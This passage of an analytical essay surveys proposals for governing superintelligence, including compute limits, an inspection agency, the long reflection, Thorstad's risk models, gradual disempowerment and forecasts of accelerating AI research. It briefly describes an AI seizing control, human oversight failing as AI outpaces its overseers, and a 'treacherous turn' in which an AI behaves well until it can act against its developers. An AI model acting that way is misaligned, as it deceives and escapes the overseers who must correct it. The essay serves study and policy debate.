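OpenAI sketched one possible design in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), published eight days before Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, signed the statement on extinction. Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that within ten years AI could conceivably exceed expert skill in most domains and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. They argued that governments couldn't just react to the danger, because it might be existential.

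They wanted the leading developers to coordinate. Major governments could set up a joint project, or everyone could agree to limit how fast frontier capability grows each year. Capability has no agreed unit, so the limit would need a proxy, such as computing power. Suppose developers could double the computing power of their largest training run each year. They would need about ten years to reach a model that required 1,000 times as much, compared with five if they could quadruple it each year. The limit would give institutions more time to prepare, but they would still have to decide what to do when the time ran out.

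The second part was an inspection agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. The agency would have authority over any project above a certain level of capability or computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards, and restrict how widely a developer deployed a model. Companies could start following some of the rules voluntarily, and individual countries could then make them law. The agency would concentrate on existential risk and let national governments decide questions such as what an AI may say.

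OpenAI also said that someone still had to discover how to make a superintelligence safe, so it treated alignment and governance as complements, much as Byrnes did.

The agency could revise its tests as researchers learned more, which would help with the first difficulty above. It might also have to keep lowering its threshold. OpenAI argued against trying to stop superintelligence, saying that the cost of building it falls every year, more organizations are trying to build it, and a ban would require something like global surveillance. But falling costs would also make dangerous projects harder for the agency's inspectors to find, as they would under Miotti's treaty.

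OpenAI's proposal is least detailed on deliberation. OpenAI wanted people around the world to decide democratically on the limits for AI systems. It admitted, "We don't yet know how to design such a mechanism", but planned to experiment. Citizens' assemblies are one candidate, though they would have to represent billions of people who differ in language, wealth and political freedom. OpenAI did not explain who would set the agency's threshold, how countries would vote or what would happen to a country that refused inspection. It was clearer that models below the threshold should not need licenses or audits, and it considered the risks of the systems then on sale, including its own, comparable to those of other internet technologies.

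### The long reflection

The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill have proposed deliberation on a far larger scale. In *The Precipice*, Ord divided humanity's future into three phases. People would first reach "existential security", where existential risk is low and stays low. They would then work out what kind of future is worth having, in a phase he called the long reflection. They would wait until after this phase to pursue their full potential, perhaps by settling other star systems. Ord suggested that the long reflection might take centuries or more, and MacAskill once mentioned a million years.

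On this view, some choices are both enormous and irreversible, so it is worth being almost certain before making them. *For A Deep Reflection* (2026) gives an example from population ethics. Under totalism, the value of a population is the sum of everyone's welfare. Under a critical-level theory, a life adds value only if its welfare is above some threshold, and subtracts value if it is below. Suppose the threshold is 2, and a civilization creates 10 billion people whose lives are barely good, with a welfare of 1 each. This is a gain of 10 billion under totalism and a loss of 10 billion under the critical-level theory. If a civilization followed totalism and filled the galaxy with such people, but the critical-level theory was correct, it would have made the worst mistake in history.

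The economist Robin Hanson attacked the proposal in *Long Reflection Is Crazy Bad Idea*, a 2021 post on his blog, Overcoming Bias. He argued that irreversible change is common and that most of it comes from many small choices. No council decided to build modern cities around the car, for example, but undoing that now would be extremely expensive. Preventing such changes for centuries would require far more intrusive control than preventing a nuclear war, and Hanson thought it would amount to a world government.

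He also doubted that the reflection would end. People who grew up in a static world of discussion might come to think it ideal. If ending it required a strong consensus, any small group could keep it going forever. The consensus rule in MIRI's draft has the same weakness, though it would give only two countries a veto. Stocker, in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, had earlier questioned whether people could solve moral philosophy in a vacuum, and asked why anyone who could sustain the project for 10,000 years would want to stop.

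In July 2026, during a discussion of a related proposal in Dai's *The Long (Self-)Correction* (2026), Ord replied that Hanson had attacked a straw man. He said that neither he nor MacAskill had ever suggested banning all new technology. They would delay only radical steps, such as building superintelligence or spreading through the galaxy, until people knew that the risk was low or unavoidable. Safer tools, such as programs that prove theorems, could keep improving. Ord wanted no formal structure for the reflection, since moral progress over the past 3,000 years hadn't had one. He thought the reflection should ideally last thousands of years.

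This answers Hanson's complaint about freezing society, but only part of his complaint about world government. For thousands of years, someone would still have to stop every country from building superintelligence. Ord's book favors the minimum of binding international rules needed to prevent one or two countries from endangering everyone, but even these rules would have to outlast every treaty now in force.

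Dai doubts that more time would be enough. He argues that people are bad at philosophy, easy to manipulate, driven by status, and unaware of how incompetent they are, so they can't safely oversee a powerful AI or serve as the model for its values. He wants a long process of correcting these flaws first. Ord largely agreed, and said he saw this correction as part of the long reflection. But Ord would secure humanity first, while Dai thinks it can't be secured until the correction is mostly finished, because people might lock in a mistake along the way.

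*For A Deep Reflection* proposes a much quicker version, in which AI would do most of the thinking and might make more progress in a few years than people could in 1,000. That is more practical than waiting millennia, but it uses superintelligence to help make decisions that Ord would make before building it. People would also have to solve alignment first, or they couldn't trust the advice. One commenter on the essay objected that long chains of reasoning go wrong unless people test them against the world. If each step has a 95% chance of being right, a chain of 20 steps has only a 36% chance of being right, and having AI produce the steps faster doesn't improve those odds.

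MacAskill now treats the long reflection as one version of a broader idea. His *Viatopia* (Forethought, 2026) describes a society that doesn't know its final destination but is in a good position to find one. Such a society keeps many futures possible and organizes collective deliberation so that better arguments win over time. MacAskill rejects fixed utopias because earlier generations' ideas of a perfect society look appalling today. He also thinks that solving urgent problems one at a time, roughly as von Neumann recommended, won't be enough during the arrival of superintelligence, because many huge problems will come at once and people will need some way to choose between, say, curing diseases sooner and slowing down for safety.

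Viatopia is meant to keep a society's options open, but it also has to be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn it, so it must rule out at least one option. Its founders would need to get the rules of deliberation roughly right at the start, so even this proposal depends on an early decision.

Ord and Casper both want long deliberation, but for nearly opposite reasons. Ord would leave most of it until humanity is secure and has time to think about the good life. Casper wants it because he expects humanity never to be secure, although one commenter on his essay thought the challenge would last a few decades at most. An institution built for Ord's purpose might move slowly and include philosophers, while one built for Casper's would need inspectors who can act at short notice.

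### Who gains from delay

The most damaging objection to the view that safety takes continuing deliberation is that endless discussion benefits anyone who profits in the meantime. A company that is allowed to keep building during the talks has little reason to want them to end. Each new study or consultation also gives the company time to become harder to regulate, as Collingridge's dilemma predicts.

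*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) describes two precedents, the debates over tobacco around 1965 and fossil fuels around 1985, in which people used calls for "evidence-based" policy to play down the urgency, delay regulation and protect the industry. A demand for more evidence sounds like something a deliberative body should welcome, so it is hard to tell an honest request from a tactical one. Casper has accused AI companies of benefiting when people treat safety as a purely technical problem, but they could benefit just as much from endless deliberation.

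Casper and colleagues argue that the first aim of regulation should be to produce evidence about the risks, and they list 15 regulatory goals that would help governments identify, study and deliberate about them. They found that Brazil, Canada, China, the European Union, South Korea, Britain and the United States all had substantial room to do more. Governments can adopt rules that produce evidence early on, because such rules don't presuppose how serious the risks are. For instance, a government can require companies to report serious incidents before anyone has shown that such incidents are common, which prevents companies from citing a lack of evidence while withholding it.

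Reporting rules would still let a company build whatever it liked during deliberation. Who gains from delay depends largely on what the law permits in that period. Developers gain from delay if they may build until governments agree on limits, but if they must wait until governments agree that building is safe, they have a strong reason to supply evidence and reach a decision. This is probably the best argument for combining long deliberation with a pause, as Casper does. But a pause would also benefit some parties, such as companies that are behind and want time to catch up, and patients would wait longer for new treatments.

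Negotiators can also limit the delay by adopting an imperfect rule now and setting a date to reconsider it. Intelsat's members did this, and their satellites carried calls for years before the members agreed on the final terms.

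## Whether the danger comes once or continues

How long people must govern superintelligence depends on how long it stays dangerous. Ord expects humanity to reach safety one day, but Casper expects the struggle never to end. The answer also affects the value of safety work, because the most ambitious argument for prioritizing it counts people who would be born long after the danger had passed.

That argument owes much to the philosopher Derek Parfit, who in 1984 compared a war that kills 99% of humanity with one that kills everybody. He thought the second would be many times worse, because the survivors of the first could rebuild and have descendants. If 10 billion people were born in every century for the next million years, extinction today would prevent 100 trillion births. Lowering the risk of extinction by 0.01 percentage points would then save 10 billion lives in expectation, compared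 with 800,000 if we count only people alive today.

Some people reject this reasoning because they don't think that never existing harms anyone. David Thorstad, who also doubts that an intelligence explosion could happen, is willing to count future lives fully, but argues in *High risk, low reward* (2023) that reducing the risk of extinction is usually less valuable when that risk is high.

### What one safer century is worth

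Thorstad starts with a simple model that he credits to Ord. Each century of human existence has the same value, v, and carries the same risk of extinction, r. Humanity gets a century's value only if it survives that century, so the expected value of the future is

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth 4v, or four centuries of human life. At 0.1% it is worth 999v.

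Now suppose that a project cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and changes nothing afterward. It raises the chance of surviving the century by f × r. Survivors get this century's v plus the future that follows it, v(1 − r)/r, which add up to v/r. The project is therefore worth

f × r × v/r = f × v

The level of risk cancels out, so halving a 20% risk is worth exactly as much as halving a 2% risk. Each is worth half a century of human life. A higher risk gives the project more danger to remove, but it also makes the descendants of the people saved more likely to die in a later century's catastrophe. Even removing this century's risk completely is worth only v, the value of one century of human life.

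Measuring the reduction in percentage points makes the result stranger. Lowering the risk by 0.1 points is worth 0.5v if the risk starts at 0.2%, but only 0.005v if it starts at 20%. The same reduction is a hundred times less valuable at the higher risk, even though most people would take a high risk as a reason to spend more.

Assuming that later centuries will be better greatly raises the value of reducing risk only when the risk is already low. If a century's value grows with the square of the number of centuries elapsed, cutting a 20% risk per century by a tenth is worth 4.5v instead of 0.1v. At 0.2% per century, the same cut is worth almost 50,000v. Exponential growth of 25% per century would make the future infinitely valuable even at a 20% risk, but Thorstad thinks such growth can't last. If income per person grew by 2.1% a year, it would exceed 10¹⁰⁰ dollars within 110 centuries.

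The result changes if the danger passes. Suppose the risk is r this century and q, a much lower figure, in every later one. Surviving this century is then worth v/q instead of v/r, so the project gains

f × r × v/q

With r = 0.2 and f = 0.1, the project raises the chance of survival by two percentage points. If the risk stays at 20% forever, this is worth 0.02 × 5v = 0.1v. If the risk falls to 0.1% (q = 0.001), the same project is worth 0.02 × 1,000v = 20v, two hundred times as much.

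The dangerous period also has to be short. The table shows the value of this project for periods of different lengths. The first column comes from the formula above and the others from Thorstad's more general version.

| Risk per century afterward | 1 century of peril | 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 2v | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
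| 0.1% | 20v | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v |
| 0.01% | 200v | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3v |

Thorstad compares a short period of peril to a weekend on which you have a 20% chance of dying each day, with a long and happy life to follow if you survive. You should do a great deal to survive the weekend. But if every day for a year is like that, you will almost certainly die whatever you do, and you might as well enjoy the time you have.

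### Whether the perils would end

The astronomical case for priority therefore depends on the time of perils ending soon and leaving humanity very safe. The astronomer Carl Sagan, who coined the phrase, thought the danger came from people growing powerful faster than they grew wise. Ord hopes that humanity will mature and become more patient, prudent and united. Thorstad replies that neither explains how wisdom would lower the risk by the enormous factor required. For example, a country with 5% of the world's people that cares only about its own citizens already counts a twentieth of the harm from extinction. If unity led it to care about everyone, preventing extinction would matter at most twenty times as much to it, but the risk has to fall by a factor of 200, from 20% to 0.1%.

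The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner argues in more detail that as people get richer, they gain less from buying more things and have more to lose by dying. A sensible society would therefore move workers and research into safety, and the risk would rise for a while and then fall toward zero, as some kinds of pollution do in rich countries. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for a time of perils, but he points out that consumption causes the risk in Aschenbrenner's model, while most pessimists fear new technologies. Safety research can also be dangerous, since equipment that deflects asteroids away from the Earth could also deflect them toward it. Each country would also rather let others pay for everyone's safety.

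Space settlement seems even less likely to bring the risk down soon. Colonies on other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord estimates the total natural risk at only 1 in 10,000 over the next century. A few colonists on Mars could probably do little to stop a superintelligence that had taken over the Earth.

Thorstad deliberately sets aside the argument that matters most for superintelligence, that AI itself could end the time of perils. An aligned superintelligence might detect engineered viruses before they spread, or help a singleton stop anyone from building dangerous weapons. Making superintelligence safe would then lower humanity's risk from r to q, and could have astronomical value. But a singleton could also become a permanent tyranny, and Casper doubts that anyone will achieve the necessary monopoly.

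Some defenders of priority compare building superintelligence to putting up the sail on a small boat. The sailor may fall overboard while doing it, but is fairly safe once the sail is up. The danger of nuclear war, by contrast, has lasted since 1945 and rises and falls with relations between governments. Superintelligence could be dangerous in both ways. Building the first one safely would be a single step, but others could keep building unsafe ones for as long as the technology existed.

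The possibility that the perils will end matters even if we are unsure of it. Someone who gives a 10% chance to the 20v case, and otherwise expects constant risk, should value the project at about 2v. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it overconfident to call human survival for a billion years either very likely or very unlikely. The reply adds that even a constant risk may be lower than people assume. The economist Nicholas Stern used 0.1% a year, and another economist, Yew-Kwang Ng, thinks that is at least ten times too high.

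The choice of q can also determine the answer in advance. *Why are these expected values finite even in the limit?*, a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes a model in which the later risk never falls below 1 in 10,000 per period. If a period is a year, the chance of surviving another million years is about 1 in 10⁴³, so the model practically rules out a long future by assumption. A q of 0.1% per century is much lower, but the chance of surviving that long is still only about 1 in 22,000. *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, by Muñoz Morán, extends the calculation to more realistic paths of risk and to projects whose effects vary in duration. Any such calculation still needs an estimate of the risk in distant centuries, for which nobody has data.

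### What happens to the two claims

These results make the two claims harder to reconcile. If the risk stayed at 20% per century, governance would have to be permanent, but the case for priority based on the astronomical value of the future would fail.

A defender of both claims can answer that the risk will fall because governance continues. Flying is very safe, for instance, but it would soon become dangerous if mechanics stopped inspecting planes. By Thorstad's formulas, cutting a 20% risk by 90% for one century is worth 0.9v, while an institution that did so in every century would be worth 45v, fifty times as much. But such an institution would be hard to sustain. To keep the risk at 0.1% per century, institutions would have to go 1,000 centuries on average without a fatal failure, and few national constitutions now in force are even one century old.

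The case for priority holds even if the perils never end. In the simple model, a century's safety is worth at most v, but v is the value of everything good that happens to billions of people over 100 years. The argument based on people now alive doesn't depend on distant centuries. Thorstad allows that some projects may be cheap enough to justify by their benefits to people alive today, and he has some sympathy with Ord's complaint that the world spends more on ice cream than on preventing existential catastrophe. But if the perils continue, such projects may not be astronomically more valuable than fighting poverty. A project that lowers this century's risk by a trillionth is worth a trillionth of the century's value, and Thorstad thinks that lifting several people out of poverty could be worth more.

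### Sudden and cumulative catastrophe

So far, we have treated extinction as something that either happens in a given century or doesn't. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two ways an existential catastrophe could happen. On the decisive hypothesis, an abrupt event, such as a superintelligence seizing control, kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. On the accumulative hypothesis, smaller harms weaken society over many years, until a shock it could once have survived causes permanent collapse.

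Her example of the accumulative kind is set in 2040 and involves no superintelligence. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake videos and personalized propaganda have made rational public debate almost impossible, and the world economy has split into American and Chinese blocs. An AI-driven cyberattack then blacks out parts of three continents. Markets crash, people riot, regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and governments are too busy with their own crises to organize a common response.

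Civilizations have often collapsed without causing human extinction. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread worldwide, but not that the damage would be permanent, since the world economy was larger in 2021 than in 2019.

The two kinds of danger need different institutions. For decisive risks, Kasirzadeh wants central control like that over nuclear weapons, with international monitoring of advanced AI and a coordinated emergency response. For accumulative risks, she wants many bodies that each watch one sector and share what they find, much as financial regulators look for weaknesses in the whole banking system. A single treaty might in principle deal with the decisive danger, but no single act could remove an accumulative danger, because it has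 many causes.

Accumulating harm also changes the earlier calculation, in which a project is worth f × v on the assumption that it affects only this century's risk. A society that prevents the damage now enters the next century stronger, so work on ordinary harms such as fraud and propaganda might lower the risk for a long time.

### Losing influence without a takeover

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a danger that can arise without a shock to trigger it. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people. In the United States, about 60% of GDP goes to labor and consumer spending accounts for about 70%, so businesses need workers and customers. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, who can refuse to cooperate. Even harmful ideologies have depended on human followers, and have tended to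 disappear when they ruined the communities that adopted them.

AI could end this dependence on people. A company that replaces its staff with AI can undercut one that doesn't. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. An automated army wouldn't refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues compare such governments to "rentier states", which get much of their income from sources such as oil and so depend less on their people. Fixing one problem may also worsen another. If the state supports everyone who has lost a job, people get their income back, but they then rely on a government that no longer needs their work or taxes.

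People could gradually lose the ability to change course even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked. They might stay rich for a while and lose only their influence, but later be unable to afford land or energy because AI-run businesses could pay more. Kulveit and colleagues think that the loss could become permanent and even lead to extinction, and that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping it.

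If this argument is right, perfectly aligning individual systems would not be enough, which supports the view that no technical breakthrough can settle the matter. But it also threatens long deliberation, because the voters and officials who would deliberate are the people losing influence. They would need to secure their rights while governments still needed them. Norway offers some hope because it was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, but it has always needed human soldiers and officials.

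Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both these accounts include feedback that makes things worse but none that counteracts it. People who feel that a technology threatens their freedom often resist it, and countries respond differently. For example, Jedlička thinks the European Union's tradition of protecting workers may help it absorb job losses. He uses "social singularity" for the point at which reactions to an expected superintelligence become strong enough to redirect AI development. This could happen before anyone has built one, in which case fear of superintelligence could prevent it from being built.

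The campaign for a ban already shows that people won't just passively accept the process. However, Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and stop it, and they answer that anyone who holds back is at a competitive disadvantage. Countries that restrict AI to protect their citizens' influence may therefore become weaker than countries that don't. Jedlička doesn't promise a good outcome either. He thinks the authorities might delay change for decades if they suppressed an uprising.

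### Whether the challenge lasts only a few decades

The commenter on Casper's essay who expected the challenge to last a few decades at most thought people could solve most coordination problems by being smarter. On this view, humanity will soon hand control to more capable successors, such as aligned AI systems or people with enhanced intelligence, which are very unlikely to face today's institutional difficulties. The present generation therefore only has to get the handover right, and much of that work is technical.

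Casper answered that the disagreement was about whether ordinary human institutions would inevitably, or should, lose control to a small regime that took over the world. He thought this unlikely and warned that people could easily use the idea to justify harmful acts. The commenter replied that no small regime was necessary. Governments had already changed with the spread of democracy and the internet, and in the commenter's view, smarter institutions could solve coordination problems more honestly and with less harm than people have in the past.

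Casper's answer doesn't fully meet the argument, because many governments could get better advice without any of them ruling the rest. But the commenter relies too heavily on intelligence. Greater intelligence would help two governments that want a treaty but can't work out how to verify it. It would help much less if they both wanted the same island, since cleverer advisers might find either a compromise or a better way to seize the island.

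The commenter and Kulveit and colleagues could be describing the same event: people pass most decisions to more capable systems, which one side regards as a success and the other as a catastrophe. Which it would be depends on whether those systems would keep serving people's interests, and whether people could take back control if they didn't.

Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, gives a reason to doubt that they could. Theories of government assume that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds, so that a citizen who makes the effort can follow a judge's reasoning. Rost imagines a superintelligence with authority over one limited task, such as checking compliance with treaties. Human institutions can suspend or dissolve it and must periodically renew its mandate. Rost also assumes that it tries to do its job, so the problems that follow arise even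 if it is roughly aligned.

Legislators overseeing a central bank can read its published minutes, question its officials and replace its leaders, so if the minutes reveal little, they still have the other two safeguards. With a superintelligence, all three could fail together, because each requires overseers who can judge the system's work. If they couldn't judge it, they wouldn't be able to follow its explanations or know when to replace it.

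Rost tests the arrangement against six requirements for acceptable government and finds that it fails four because the system is far more capable than the citizens. Better design might solve two of these problems, by keeping the system within its limits and by not relying on a single system whose failure would be disastrous. Rost thinks new political theory is needed for the other two, which are giving citizens reasons they can assess and letting them effectively contest the system's decisions.

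Rost answers the objection that a superintelligence was bound to fail the chosen democratic standards by pointing out that existing institutions get mixed results on them. A better objection is that people can sometimes check an answer without understanding how anyone reached it. For example, a simple program can verify a proof too long for any mathematician to follow, though no program can verify that a pension reform was fair. Rost also acknowledges that several superintelligences checking one another might do better than one.

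This argument is a problem for Casper as well as for the commenter. People who handed over coordination might be unable to tell whether the handover was going well. But the people in the permanent human institutions Casper wants would also have to supervise systems that none of them understood. Rost expects safeguards to start failing together wherever AI's capabilities improve faster than people's tools for interpreting it. Permanent human oversight may therefore work only if people don't build AI they can't understand.

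### Evidence that could settle the question

Researchers could test some of these views before anyone builds a superintelligence. If the danger comes only once, safety methods should carry over from one generation of AI to the next with little change. If developers must keep inventing new safeguards because the old ones stop working, the danger looks more likely to be permanent. A fall in serious incidents would be weaker evidence that the risk is passing, because an AI might behave well until it is powerful enough to act against its developers, a possibility known as a treacherous turn.

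To tell decisive from accumulative risk, governments could study how damage spreads and how long repairs take. Suppose a cyberattack cut off a country's electricity, but engineers restored it within days and no banking crisis or riots followed. That would suggest society was still resilient. If each such shock took longer to repair than the last, Kasirzadeh's account would look more plausible. The Hugging Face break-in provides little evidence either way, because it was sudden but people contained it.

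Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring the loss of influence directly. Statisticians could track workers' share of income, how many major corporate decisions AI makes, and how much money AI systems spend unsupervised. They could also track how much popular culture people still create, how complicated laws become, and whether elections still change policy. Whether these measures move together matters most. If workers' share of American GDP fell from 60% to 30% and voters still got the policies they wanted, political power would seem to depend less on labor than Kulveit and colleagues think. If voters repeatedly chose to restrict AI and companies repeatedly got the restrictions removed, the theory would gain support and Jedlička's confidence in resistance would look misplaced.

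If more capable successors are going to take over coordination, AI advisers should soon help rival governments reach and verify agreements that they couldn't manage before. Researchers could also test Rost's worry by planting known errors in the work of a highly capable AI system and counting how many its overseers find, with and without help from other AI systems. If overseers found fewer errors as the gap in ability grew, even with the best tools, people would have little reason to expect that they could supervise a superintelligence. The astronomical case, though, depends on the risk in the year 5000, which no experiment can measure.

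## Whether there is time to deliberate

People may have only a few years to make the most important decisions about superintelligence, even though they may have to govern it for centuries. The deliberation claim assumes that deliberation can keep up with AI development, or that someone can slow development enough to make this possible.

### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, give the most detailed argument that ordinary deliberation will be too slow. They think AI will probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. This period would begin soon after AI systems can together do as much research as all human researchers, a point they expect within 20 years and perhaps much sooner.

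The argument compares the growth of human and AI research. The number of human researchers grows by about 4% a year. In early 2025, the number of AI copies that companies could run at a given level of ability was growing 25-fold a year, because the models became about 10 times more efficient to run and the supply of chips grew 2.5-fold. AI's faster growth hardly matters while AI does a tiny part of the world's research. But if AI and people each contribute one unit at the start of a year, and AI's contribution then grows 25-fold, the total rises from 2 units to 26 by the end of the year.

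Progress wouldn't speed up in proportion, because researchers duplicate one another's work and find the easy ideas first. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for both with a standard economic model:

rate of progress = α × S^0.75 ÷ A^2.4

S is research effort, A is the level of technology and α is a constant. To make progress ten times faster immediately, S has to rise by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5. As A then rises, ideas get harder to find, and S has to grow by 40% a year instead of 4% to maintain that rate of progress. After ten years, S must be 21.5 × 1.4¹⁰, or about 620 times its original level.

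MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario easily exceeds this requirement. It assumes that training runs stop growing and that advances in AI don't speed up further AI research, but AI's research effort still grows fivefold a year, or about ten million-fold in a decade. They raise the requirement to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment, and the scenario exceeds that by a factor of about a thousand.

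That margin depends on a model in which enough thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments. In a footnote, they try a less favorable formula, in which extra researchers eventually have little to do but wait for results. The same ten-million-fold increase then produces technological growth of 19.6% a year, not far above the 15% needed, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. They concede that the case is then no longer clear. It is reasonable to prepare for a century of technological progress in a decade, but that possibility is less secure than the main calculation suggests.

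MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times faster to show how such a decade would affect decision-making. The Manhattan Project starts in October 1926 and the bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, wrote that with only 24 hours to decide, they would probably have chosen a much riskier course.

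But people wouldn't speed up along with their technology, so MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest imagining the century at its normal pace with everyone awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day.

### Which decisions can wait

One response is to solve alignment and leave everything else to the aligned superintelligence. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this for some problems, but they think others have to come first:

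- Some dangers may arrive before the help does. An AI too weak to design good defenses might still help somebody make a biological weapon.
- Some opportunities close early. Countries might agree to share power while none of them knows who will lead, but the eventual leader would have less reason to sign.
- Some preparations are slow. A legislature that takes five years to reform itself can't start when superintelligence is a year away.
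- Some decisions determine what help people will get, including when superintelligent advice becomes available, who can use it and whether it deserves trust.

A government could probably postpone writing detailed tax rules for an economy run by robots, since bad rules could be changed and AI would help write better ones. Postponing such decisions makes the agenda much shorter, but it leaves the decisions that countries are least likely to agree on.

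### What the forecasters expect

The AI Futures Project sharply shortened its forecasts on November 10, 2026. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicts when there will be a "superhuman AI researcher", which roughly means that a company would choose automated researchers alone over the world's best human researchers without any AI. All the forecasters now think this will probably happen in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Less than three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had given only an even chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

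Their simpler methods gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028, and their full model, adjusted to match recent evidence, gave February 2027. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because several of the methods use figures about one company, Anthropic. The biggest influence was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the commissioned report that found Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. Lorica (2026) pointed out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's estimate of the speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included.

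Forecasters have both overestimated and underestimated the pace of AI progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measured progress was only about 65% as fast as their AI 2027 scenario had predicted, a figure they later raised to about 75%. But their August 2026 model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up from AI as large as the one they now infer from METR's assessment. Other forecasts predicted slower progress. In February, a simple model listed in METR's *Notes* predicted that 99% of AI research would be automated in around 2032.

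After METR's assessment, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offered a less alarming explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it began training models to reason at length, and Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. Each company sped up once, so Anthropic may simply have got the same benefit later.

Whether AI research has sped up once or keeps speeding up matters a great deal to anyone planning negotiations. Suppose superintelligence is ten years away at the old pace. If the pace has doubled and stays there, superintelligence is five years away, but if the pace has doubled and doubles again every year, it is two and a half years away. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks that simply extrapolating a compounding speed-up gives superintelligence within a year. Davidson (2026), in *Updates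 from METR report*, expects AI to automate AI research soon but thinks an intelligence explosion is far from inevitable, because the automated researchers might run short of computing power for their experiments.

### How much changes between two meetings

OpenAI's figures for pretraining loss seem to show an even larger change of pace. Companies first train a model to predict text, and pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. In November 2026, OpenAI published this loss for 13 models as log-perplexity. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options the model is in effect choosing among, so lower is better. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that log-perplexity had fallen by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year since February 2026.

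Suppose that governments meet once a year to revise their rules on AI. Dividing the recent pace by the old one gives the number of years of old-pace progress that they would have to catch up on at each meeting:

| Measure | Old pace | Recent pace | Years of old-pace progress between yearly meetings |
|---|---|---|---:|
| OpenAI's log-perplexity | falls 0.022 a year | falls 0.156 a year | 7.1 |
| Anthropic's capability index | 1 | about 2 | about 2 (range 1.1–2.9) |
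| Length of tasks AI can complete | doubles every 7 months | doubles every 4–4.5 months | 1.6–1.8 |

MacAskill and Moorhouse used the older figure for task length, and the newer one comes from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

The first row is probably the least reliable guide to what the delegates would face. It covers one company for less than a year. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) that Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artifact of the measurement, and that OpenAI admits its test data are limited. Mowshowitz doubts Ord's explanation. gw, another pseudonymous writer, argued in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that the delayed research and unused computing power then took effect together. If so, the fall will slow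 once OpenAI has caught up.

Loss also doesn't measure what a model learns later, when developers reward it for solving problems. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, with about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. The loss of OpenAI's models barely changed between 2023 and late 2025, while the models improved enormously.

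It is more sensible to assume about two years of progress between yearly meetings, but even that pace is hard for lawmakers to handle. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force 40 months later. ChatGPT appeared in the meantime, so legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models. At double the old pace, a law that took as long to enter into force would be overtaken by almost seven years' worth of change.

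People who see AI as a normal technology would answer that its effects arrive much later than its capabilities, but that delay gives governments little extra time to deal with what an AI does inside the company testing it.

### The evidence dilemma

If governments wait until the evidence of a danger is clear, it may be too late to act, a problem that the UN's scientific panel on AI called an evidence dilemma in its July 2026 report. But a government that acts before it knows which forecast is right may ban something harmless or require a safeguard that doesn't work. Collingridge had noticed much the same problem with other technologies. A society that depends on cars can still replace them at great expense, but it might have no way to replace a superintelligence that had escaped control.

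METR's assessment of Anthropic shows how hard it is to get good evidence in time. A small team spent 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewing roughly 15 employees. Researchers at both METR and Anthropic were still unsure how to interpret much of the evidence that Anthropic removed from the published version. Governments therefore received a conclusion they couldn't check. If OpenAI's recent trend is typical, log-perplexity now falls as much in 11 weeks as it used to in 18 months, so part of such an assessment may be out of date by the time it is published.

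Waiting makes sense when the evidence will arrive before the harm and people can repair any damage done in the meantime. Both conditions hold for many uses of AI, such as software that sorts job applications. For superintelligence, either condition could fail, and people might not know beforehand.

### Deciding in advance

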